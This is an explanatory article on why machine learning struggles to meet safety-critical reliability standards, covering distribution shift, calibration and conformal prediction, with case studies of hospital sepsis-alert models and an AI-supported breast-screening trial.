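# Open technical problems that limit reliable AI in energy, health and scientific laboratories

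## What reliability requires in energy, medicine and laboratories

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which developers fit a model to examples instead of writing a program's rules. The examples might be X-ray images labeled with diagnoses, hourly electricity demand paired with the preceding weather, or chemical recipes with their yields. The fitted model then makes predictions about new cases. Hospitals use such models to identify patients who may be getting worse, grid operators to forecast demand, and some research laboratories to choose the next experiment. Many of these settings are safety-critical, meaning a malfunction can injure people or damage property or the environment.

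Models in all these fields can score well on tests, but a good score does not mean an operator can depend on the model. Many of the technical problems in making models dependable are unsolved.

### From test scores to safety requirements

The usual way to judge a model is to count its mistakes on examples held back from training. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, puts the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, at 97.0%. That is an error rate of 3%, thirty million times the rate of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) that is a common requirement for safety-critical systems. The committee concluded that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close the gap.

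The comparison is rough. The 97.0% comes from a 2019 network and counts a photograph as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. ImageNet errors are counted per photograph, while engineers often state failure rates per hour of operation, and mistaking one dog breed for another harms nobody. Not every application needs nine nines, either. Safety engineers define risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and they call a system safe once its risk falls below the level that society tolerates. Their standards therefore set stricter requirements where the risk is greater. The National Academies give traffic lights as a candidate for the lowest of four "safety integrity levels" and an aircraft's electronic flight controls as a case for the highest. Still, the gap is more than seven orders of magnitude, so even large corrections for these differences would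 not close it.

The committee described the field as it stood at the end of 2024. By late 2026, AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Such ability does not necessarily bring reliability. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that average accuracy on a benchmark measures only what a system is capable of. An average does not show which cases went wrong, how much harm each mistake would do, or whether the system gets the same task right every time. A system that succeeds on 97% of independent attempts has less than a one in twenty chance of succeeding 100 times in a row.

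### Reliability, robustness and resilience

Reliability means performing as required under the conditions the designers planned for. Robustness means still performing acceptably when conditions differ from what they expected. Resilience is the ability to keep working, or to recover, under conditions nobody predicted.

A racing drone illustrates the difference between reliability, robustness and resilience. Its developers trained its controller by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error with rewards, and the drone beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. The National Academies report that human champions easily beat such drones when the track is slightly altered. The controller was reliable on the track it had practised on but not robust to a modest change. A resilient controller would be able to recover from damage, such as losing part of a propeller after clipping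 a gate. According to the National Academies, machine learning researchers have worked mostly on the reliability of single models, have more recently turned to robustness, and have left resilience "largely unaddressed".

According to Pan and colleagues, a claim of reliability also needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. The evidence is no longer valid when the conditions change materially, which for an AI system includes a new version of the model, a new data source or a reworded instruction. They also insist that the claim must cover the whole system. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated repair procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong, although no part appears to have failed when examined alone.

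### Distribution shift

Most departures from expected conditions cause distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Statisticians classify shifts by what changes and what stays the same. Here, *x* stands for an input, such as a photograph, and *y* for the outcome to predict, such as the object in it.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(*x*), while the relation of outcome to input, p(*y*|*x*), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night, where the objects are the same but brightness and contrast differ. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on photographs of dogs and tested on drawings of dogs.

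**Label shift** is a change in how common each outcome is, p(*y*), while the inputs that go with each outcome, p(*x*|*y*), look as they did before. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), a paper on estimating how common outcomes are, calls this prior probability shift. Influenza is an example, since the illness looks much the same all year but is far more common in winter. Suppose a test flags 90% of people who have influenza and 10% of those who do not. When one person in ten has influenza, half of the people flagged have it. When one in a hundred has it, only one in twelve of the people flagged by the same test does.

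In **concept shift**, the relation between inputs and labels, p(*y*|*x*), changes while the distribution of inputs, p(*x*), does not. A model that estimates house prices from floor area and street will underestimate them after a few years of rising prices, even though the houses have not changed. In medicine, a new clinical definition of a disease has this effect because it can change the label given to the same patient.

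The type of shift determines how engineers can detect it when monitoring a model. They can notice covariate shift from the inputs alone, before any outcomes are known, as when night images look different from day images. Pure concept shift does not change the distribution of inputs, so engineers need outcomes to detect it.

Real deployments mix these forms, and the causes are ordinary. The National Academies point to gaps in the training data, training on simulations that differ from reality, and rare cases becoming common. Their example of the last is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used on military veterans or rural patients. Even a change of equipment can reduce accuracy, as happens when models trained on images from particular MRI scanners are given images from other machines.

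A system can be designed to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in its training data, and refuse to answer, but this works less well than one would hope. A neural network learns only the features that its training task requires. If the task was to separate cars from lorries, shape was probably enough, so a vehicle that is unusual only in its markings may produce the same internal pattern as an ordinary one, and a detector that relies on that pattern cannot tell them apart. Developers respond by training on data as varied as they can find, but there is no guarantee that it will cover the next unexpected input.

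### Verification, validation and two kinds of uncertainty

Engineers have long used the terms verification and validation when deciding whether to trust a machine. Verification shows, by proof or systematic checks, that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation shows that its outputs match the real world for the intended use. The National Academies summarize verification as checking whether engineers built the system correctly, and validation as checking whether they built the right system.

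A program that sets the rate of a drug infusion pump might be required never to exceed 10 millilitres an hour. Verification means showing that no combination of inputs produces a higher setting, while validation means finding out whether patients on the pump receive a suitable dose. The program could pass verification and still harm a newborn, because the limit was sensible only for adults.

People who build scientific simulations combine the two checks with uncertainty quantification (UQ), which estimates how wrong each prediction may be. The combination is called VVUQ. In that field, verification often means only confirming that the code solves its equations correctly, and validation means comparing the solution with measurements.

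Machine learning is hard to fit into this scheme because the first step is to state the requirement. A conventional component has a written functional specification. For a learned component, the training examples serve as the specification, and they are always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. For some tasks, such as recognizing a car in an image, it is not even clear what a written requirement would look like. Formal methods can prove some narrow properties, such as that no sufficiently small change to the pixels will alter a network's answer. But these methods do not scale to large networks, and such a proof does not cover larger changes such as those caused by fog or snow. In practice, verification therefore relies on testing.

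Uncertainty has two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. If a hospital's model has data on only four patients with a rare disease, its uncertainty about the fifth is largely epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the data, so collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce it. If a blood test gives a slightly different reading each time a nurse repeats it, the resulting uncertainty is aleatoric, and a better instrument might reduce it.

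Developers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several models on the same task and measuring how much their predictions differ. They can also plot accuracy against the amount of training data. If the curve is still rising, more data will help. For aleatoric uncertainty, the National Academies recommend identifying each source and checking whether it can be removed. Some sources can't be, such as a vehicle camera's inability to see around corners.

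### Calibration

A stated uncertainty is useful only if it is accurate. A system is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match observed frequencies. For example, when a vehicle's software assigns a 99% probability that a pedestrian will head for one of a certain set of places, that prediction must be correct in 99% of such cases.

A model can be well calibrated and still lack discrimination, the ability to separate the cases that will go wrong from those that will not. For example, if one patient in ten on a ward will deteriorate, a model that assigns every patient a risk of 10% is perfectly calibrated but does not help staff decide whom to visit first. A model can also rank patients correctly but be poorly calibrated, assigning a risk of 90% to people whose real risk is 30%. Pan and colleagues note that a system needs both calibration and discrimination when a threshold on its confidence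 determines whether it acts, abstains or hands the case to a person.

Poor calibration is often easy to fix. Temperature scaling, for example, adjusts a single number that makes all of a classifier's probabilities more or less extreme, and a small set of fresh examples is enough to tune it. But these examples must resemble the cases seen after deployment. In the influenza example, "50% likely to be ill" was accurate in winter but badly wrong in summer.

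### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction goes further than adjusting probabilities by turning a model's outputs into sets or intervals that contain the true value at a chosen rate. This rate is mathematically guaranteed even if the model is poor. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version. It works as follows, where *a* is the error rate the user will accept.

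1. Hold out *n* examples with known outcomes that played no part in training the model.
2. Compute a score for each, larger when the model's prediction was worse. For a numerical prediction the score can simply be the size of the error.
3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *a*)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean "round up to a whole number".
4. For a new input, report every outcome whose score would not exceed the threshold. For a numerical prediction this is the prediction plus or minus the threshold.

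Suppose a laboratory has a model that predicts melting points, and its chemists hold out 99 compounds with measured melting points. They want intervals that contain the true melting point 90% of the time, so *n* = 99 and *a* = 0.1. The formula gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 errors. If that error is 14 degrees and the model predicts 212 degrees for a new compound, the chemists report an interval from 198 to 226 degrees.

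If nothing distinguishes the new compound from the 99 others, its unknown error is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. The interval contains the true melting point exactly when that error is among the 90 smallest, so the chance is 90% (leaving ties aside). This holds regardless of the model's quality, although a poor model has larger errors and therefore a larger threshold and wider intervals.

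The argument does assume that nothing distinguishes the new compound from those used for calibration, a condition called exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable when it is equally likely to appear in any order. Random draws from one population satisfy this. The guarantee therefore depends on the data rather than the model, and *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that the calibration scores must be representative of the scores that arise in deployment. If the chemists calibrate on one family of compounds and then turn to another, the 90% guarantee is no longer justified.

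Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. A laboratory has only one calibration set, and with 99 examples the true coverage of its intervals has a standard deviation of about three percentage points around 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 examples, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%. The method also does not limit how far the true values may fall outside the intervals in the remaining 10% of cases.

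A more serious problem is that an average over all cases can hide a group for which the method fails completely. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the prediction sets always contain the truth for group A and never for group B, coverage is 90% as promised, but the sets are useless to everyone in group B. Calibrating each group separately solves the problem for groups that are named in advance and have enough examples, but this approach cannot be extended to each individual. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews results showing that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee useful coverage for every possible input. A doctor who reads "90%" beside a patient's name will tend to mistake it for a statement about that patient.

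Distribution shift breaks the guarantee in a related way. In another example from the same tutorial, engineers calibrate a system for reading MRI scans on equal numbers of infants and adults, then use it where 95% of patients are adults. Suppose, for illustration, that the prediction sets contain the correct diagnosis for 99% of infants and 81% of adults. Coverage would fall from 90% in calibration to about 82% in use, even though neither the software nor the patients' diseases had changed.

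Engineers can correct this failure if they know the new mix. They weight each calibration score by the ratio of its input's new frequency to its old one, here 1.9 for an adult and 0.1 for an infant, and take the threshold from the weighted scores. This works only for covariate shift of a known size. When conditions drift slowly by an unknown amount, giving more weight to recent examples helps, but the loss of coverage then depends on how far conditions have moved, which nobody knows exactly. Both methods are valuable where a hospital or laboratory understands what has changed, but they offer little protection against a change that nobody has noticed.

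The formula in step 3 yields a usable threshold only if *n* is at least 1/*a* − 1. That means nine examples for 90% coverage, but 999,999,999 for an error rate of one in a billion. Conformal prediction is a good way to state that a model errs one time in ten or one time in a hundred, but it is not enough on its own to establish the nine nines of reliability that safety engineers seek.

### Why data on failures are scarce

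All these methods need examples, and the most important ones are the hardest to get. Operators of dangerous equipment work to prevent failures, so the better they do their job, the fewer failures there are to learn from. In 2022 the risk of a fatal accident on a commercial jet was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, according to the National Academies, a person would fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Accidents this rare provide very little data for training a model. In hospitals, when a doctor intervenes and the patient recovers, the record does not show what would have happened without the intervention.

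Developers also cannot produce the missing data deliberately, because no hospital will let patients deteriorate and no grid operator will allow a blackout just to provide more examples. They use simulated failures instead, and accept a distribution shift between these and real ones.

Training worsens the effect of this scarcity because a learning algorithm normally minimises average error, which errors on rare cases hardly affect. Suppose a dangerous condition occurs once in 10,000 cases and a hospital has 100,000 records, ten of which show it. A model that misses all ten can still be 99.99% accurate. Testing the model on those ten alone is only slightly more informative. If it catches nine, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Developers can give errors on dangerous cases more weight in training, which corrects the imbalance but adds no information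 about those cases.

Pan and colleagues approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. They observe that most failures of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on their own, are harmless, but a few are catastrophic. Expected severity therefore depends mainly on events that rarely appear in the data, and random testing seldom produces the conditions for them either. For this reason, Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, in which engineers deliberately inject errors, bad weather or faulty tools. The advice is sound, but such tests cover only the failures that somebody has thought of. The usual estimates of how well a system handles novelty rest on the assumption that the novelties used in testing are typical of those to come. The National Academies concede that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

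### Questions to ask of any system

Four questions bring these ideas to bear on a particular hospital, power grid or laboratory.

An account of what can go wrong has to include how severe errors are as well as how often they occur. A missed illness and a false alarm each count as one error in an accuracy score, but they rarely do equal harm.

Applications differ in how soon a prediction can be checked. A prediction of where a pedestrian will walk can be checked within seconds, so engineers can recalibrate the system while it runs. A cancer that a screening program misses may not be discovered until years later. Until then, nobody can measure calibration on current patients, and a concept shift can go unnoticed.

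A requirement must be stated exactly before anyone can prove that a system meets it. A voltage limit is a number, so an engineer can at least try to prove that a controller respects it. Doctors disagree about when a patient needs a doctor immediately, so someone would first have to replace that judgement with a more exact requirement.

Reliability depends partly on what takes over when the model fails. Safety engineers have long built dependable systems from undependable parts by adding backups, such as a radar that still works when the camera does not. If six components each fail 3% of the time and their failures are independent, all six will fail together less than once in a billion tries. But failures are seldom independent. Fog that blocks one camera's view also blocks the others', and models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same cases. A human supervisor is a more independent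 backup, but the National Academies cite studies in which people's monitoring of robots broke down as the tasks became more complex and the robots more numerous.

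## Hospital prediction tools: sepsis alerts and breast screening

Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals, and patients who receive antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive. Early sepsis is easy to miss because many other illnesses also cause fever, a fast pulse or confusion. Hundreds of hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model to get a warning before the condition is obvious. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells electronic health records, the software hospital staff use to enter and look up patient information.

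### What the model predicts and how an alert reaches staff

The first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, is a logistic regression. It takes items from a patient's record, such as demographic details, laboratory results and medication orders, multiplies them by fixed weights, adds them up and converts the total to a score from 0 to 100. Epic chose the weights using more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 or 20 minutes.

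Each hospital picks the score that triggers an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between five and eight, and the University of Michigan's hospitals chose six. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes two Houston emergency departments that used the same threshold. Once a patient's score reached six, a pop-up warning interrupted doctors and nurses, but only when they opened that patient's chart.

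No single test shows whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers define it from the patient's record. Under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, a patient has sepsis when organ function worsens by a set amount around the time staff suspect an infection. A computer infers that suspicion if staff ordered a culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow microbes from a sample, and also gave antibiotics. The event the model is meant to predict therefore depends partly on what clinicians do.

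### The first independent test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. None of the model's training data came from Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations (7%).

Studies of such models usually report discrimination as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic's documents and earlier work with other health systems had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the value at Michigan was 0.63.

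At the hospital's threshold of six, the model flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). It missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. In most of the cases it correctly flagged, staff were already acting. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged, or 7% of all patients with sepsis, had not received timely antibiotics.

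Epic replied that Michigan had not tuned the model before using it and had chosen a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to flag more possible cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports the company's view that attending doctors and nurses should use a higher threshold. That would have produced fewer false alerts, but the model would also have caught less than the 33% of cases it did catch. It would not have changed the AUROC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds.

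When false alerts are frequent, staff learn to ignore true ones as well, a problem known as alert fatigue. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026).

### A different mix of patients

One explanation for the poor result is distribution shift. Michigan's patients, and its staff's habits of ordering tests and recording results, differed from those at the three health systems that supplied the training data. The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the mix of patients at every hospital within weeks.

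Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts in four health systems. Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. Nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

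Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, which removed many low-risk patients and so raised the share of patients with sepsis alerts. But this cannot explain the increase in the number of alerts, so the patients who remained or arrived must also have had higher scores. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether those scores were wrong. Many COVID-19 patients were gravely ill, and some of the alerts may have correctly identified patients in danger. But hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial infections, which antibiotics can treat, rather than viral ones, which they cannot.

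Label shift matters here too. As with the influenza test, a smaller share of alerts is true where the illness is rarer, and Bayes' rule gives the share:

share true = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of patients who have sepsis, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model does not flag. At a hospital where prevalence is 7%, 70 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis. A model with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 would flag 56 of them, along with 93 of the 930 patients without sepsis, so 38% of its 149 alerts would be true. At a hospital where prevalence is 2%, the same model would flag 16 of the 20 patients with sepsis and 98 of the 980 without it, so only 14% of its alerts would be true.

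The range from 2% to 7% is realistic. In a 2026 study of Epic's revised model, the rates at four US health systems ran from 2.2% to 7.1%. Sensitivity and specificity also vary from place to place. It is easier for a model to identify one very sick person in a waiting room full of people with sprained ankles than in an intensive care unit, where almost everyone has abnormal blood pressure and failing organs.

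### Clinicians' suspicions in the inputs

The Epic model also had a defect unrelated to any change in patients. Its inputs included treatments such as antibiotics. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order enters the record and raises the score. The prediction may well be correct, but the doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the answer.

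Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such predictions. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. For each, they found when staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers then scored the model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions.

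| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff began tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the last row is no better than chance. About 5% of all patients had sepsis, and so did about 5% of flagged patients, so an alert at that stage did not help staff identify who had sepsis. The first row shows how the model could look excellent. Even the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), an account of the study for the public, described the 0.87 as correctly identifying a high-risk patient 87% of the time. That description is easy to misread as the share of sepsis cases caught.

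Leakage is only part of the explanation, because early predictions are harder for any model when the record contains less data. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on file when the first order came, against 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but none of the clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger drop suggests that the Epic model was affected by its reliance on clinicians' behavior as well as by the shortage of data.

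The Houston study used a different definition of sepsis and a different population but had a similar result on timing. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data, which addresses some of the distribution shift. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

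The revised sepsis model is clearly better at predicting sepsis than the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had retrained the revised model locally. The revised model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. It still achieved 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate tests, so most of its accuracy did not depend on those orders.

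The differences between hospitals remained large. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its threshold at 14 and another at 37, so a threshold copied from one hospital could perform very differently at another. The model did best where most sepsis began before patients reached a ward, and worst at the large referral hospitals with the most complicated patients. It also cannot give a reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At the four sites, between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases began before a reliable score was available, and the researchers excluded these cases from the accuracy figures.

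False alerts are still the main burden. At the threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. Staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop it within the next 12 hours.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern US. They ran it in shadow mode, meaning the software scored live patients and logged the results without showing them to anyone. The same scores for the same 198,494 encounters gave an AUROC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition the US government uses to judge hospitals' quality of care, and 0.85 under the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. Sepsis was also more than twice as common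 under Sepsis-3 (2.9%) as under the quality-of-care definition (1.2%), and as the Bayes example showed, that difference alone changes how many alerts count as true.

Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran's test and concluded that the revised model did not lose accuracy when they counted only predictions made before clinicians recognized sepsis. That holds for predictions made before blood cultures and antibiotics, but for those made before the first lactate order, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75, which is still far above the original model's 0.47. The size of the real loss is hard to judge because a measure of precision rose, probably because this comparison included a different mix of patients.

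An evaluation at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system around Boston, suggests that the usual evaluation method makes all these models look more accurate than they are. Most studies give each patient one score, the model's highest before sepsis began or, for a patient without sepsis, during the whole stay. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, obtained an AUROC of 0.86 this way. When they instead tested each hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from six to 24.

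The per-patient method is flawed because clinicians don't know in advance which score will be a patient's highest or when sepsis will begin. It also ignores false alerts that come long before the sepsis. Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53 because early false alerts silenced later true ones. Tufts used Epic's general version without local training, which may explain part of the difference from other hospitals. In the four-system study, counting individual predictions over 12 hours lowered the AUROC only to between 0.75 and 0.85.

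Even an accurate prediction of Sepsis-3 may arrive too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before Sepsis-3 onset. At Mass General Brigham, the median warning came 3.4 hours before onset when the threshold was chosen to balance missed cases against false alerts. The two figures come from different patients and cannot be subtracted directly, but they raise the possibility that developers have trained models to predict the wrong moment.

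### When an alert changes the data

Acting on an alert changes the records that researchers later use to judge its accuracy. This can make the alert look more or less accurate than it is.

Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without intervention. Staff respond quickly and prevent it in ten of them. Those ten successful alerts are recorded as false, leaving 20 true alerts and 80 false ones, so the tool's apparent precision drops from 30% to 20%.

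The opposite error comes from the definition of sepsis. An alert may prompt a cautious doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose kidneys are failing for some other reason. Those orders count as evidence of a suspected infection, so the patient meets the Sepsis-3 criteria and the alert appears correct. Ostermayer and colleagues also note that orders prompted by an alert can feed back into the model and alter its later scores. If a developer retrains the model on such records, it will learn partly from the effects of its own alerts.

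Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that their results could be inflated because staff at all four health systems were seeing the alerts. They suggest that the effect was small, since the rate of sepsis did not change after the new model arrived and staff had already been working with alerts from the old one. These are reasonable points, although the rate would also have stayed stable if similar numbers of cases were prevented and added. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

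Shadow mode avoids the problem, which makes the results from Mass General Brigham and Tufts easier to interpret. But because clinicians don't see the scores, shadow mode cannot show whether alerts improve care.

### Systems reported to save lives

Two other systems have better evidence on that question. Nurses and intensive care doctors helped design the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a community hospital where TREWS replaced a simpler alert that popped up whenever a patient met a fixed list of criteria.

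Adams and colleagues studied TREWS across more than 590,000 patient encounters at five hospitals, in which 6,877 patients met sepsis criteria. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) after adjustment for differences between patients. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review that reports these figures, cautions that the study did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly.

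A clinician may confirm an alert quickly because the case is a textbook one that responds well to treatment, or because the ward is quiet and well staffed. Either would lower mortality among the promptly confirmed patients even if the alert had no effect. Statistical adjustment can remove only recorded differences. The study compared faster and slower responses to an alert, so it supports responding promptly but does not show how the same patients would have fared in a hospital without TREWS.

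The other system, COMPOSER, was built at the University of California San Diego and directly addresses distribution shift. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*. A neural network first condenses a patient's data into a short list of numbers. The software then uses a form of conformal prediction to compare these numbers with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the new patient does not resemble either group closely enough, the software marks the case "indeterminate" and gives no risk score. This can happen because the patient is unusual, or because too many measurements are missing or wrong.

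In tests on more than six million time windows from two health systems, COMPOSER gave an "indeterminate" label instead of a score to about 20% of the windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it. It left every relevant window unscored for only about 1% of patients with sepsis. It produced 77% to 85% fewer false alarms than simpler models. Its developers acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. This matters because withholding a score protects the patient only if a person then looks more closely.

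Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied 6,217 patients with sepsis in two San Diego emergency departments during the 705 days before COMPOSER's alerts began and the 145 days after. The alerts went to nurses, who each received fewer than two a month and usually responded that they would notify a doctor immediately. Mortality after the launch was 9.5%. The researchers' statistical model predicted 11.4% without the alerts, a difference of 1.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5).

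Much of this benefit depends on an estimate that mortality would otherwise have risen. Actual mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The estimate could be right, since the later period ran from December to April, when hospitals see more respiratory infections, but it depends on the statistical model's assumptions. The drop was statistically significant at one hospital but not at the other.

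Better detection can also lower the recorded death rate without improving anyone's treatment. If alerts lead staff to test more people, they find milder cases, and the share of sepsis patients who die falls. In San Diego the number of patients meeting sepsis criteria rose from about 7.2 a day to 7.9. This is weak evidence of such an effect, because the rise might be seasonal and the patients' median severity was the same in both periods. A before-and-after study cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time. The researchers knew of no other quality improvement project under way, but the launch itself may have made staff more alert to sepsis.

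Randomized trials would address these objections, and they are possible for sepsis alerts. One small trial randomly assigned 142 patients and found lower mortality with a machine learning alert. A trial in Thailand randomized groups of patients instead of individuals. About 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under usual care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review that includes the Thai trial, found that only three of its 11 studies had measured the effects of alerts in real use. There is fairly strong evidence that a good alert can speed up treatment. The evidence that it saves lives is promising but comes mostly from study designs that cannot rule out other causes.

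### Why breast screening has a large randomized trial

Breast cancer screening has the kind of evidence that sepsis prediction lacks. In many European programs, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), but there are too few radiologists to do this comfortably. Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues tested whether AI could share the work in Sweden's MASAI trial, which enrolled about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022.

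The researchers randomly assigned each woman to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination in the usual way. In the other group, software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for higher-risk examinations the software also marked suspicious areas. The software never decided on its own whether to call a woman back for further tests.

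Radiologists working with the software found 338 cancers among 53,043 women, or 6.4 per 1,000. Radiologists using standard reading found 262 among 52,872, or 5.0 per 1,000. The rate of false alarms was almost the same, at 1.5% with the software and 1.4% with standard reading. The number of readings was 44% lower with the software, at 61,248 compared with 109,692.

Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not necessarily a benefit. Lång and colleagues therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between a clear screening result and the next appointment. Many of these are fast-growing or were missed by radiologists. The results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Because that range includes 1,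 the trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. But the researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if it was at most 20% worse, and the upper limit of 1.18 meets that standard. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

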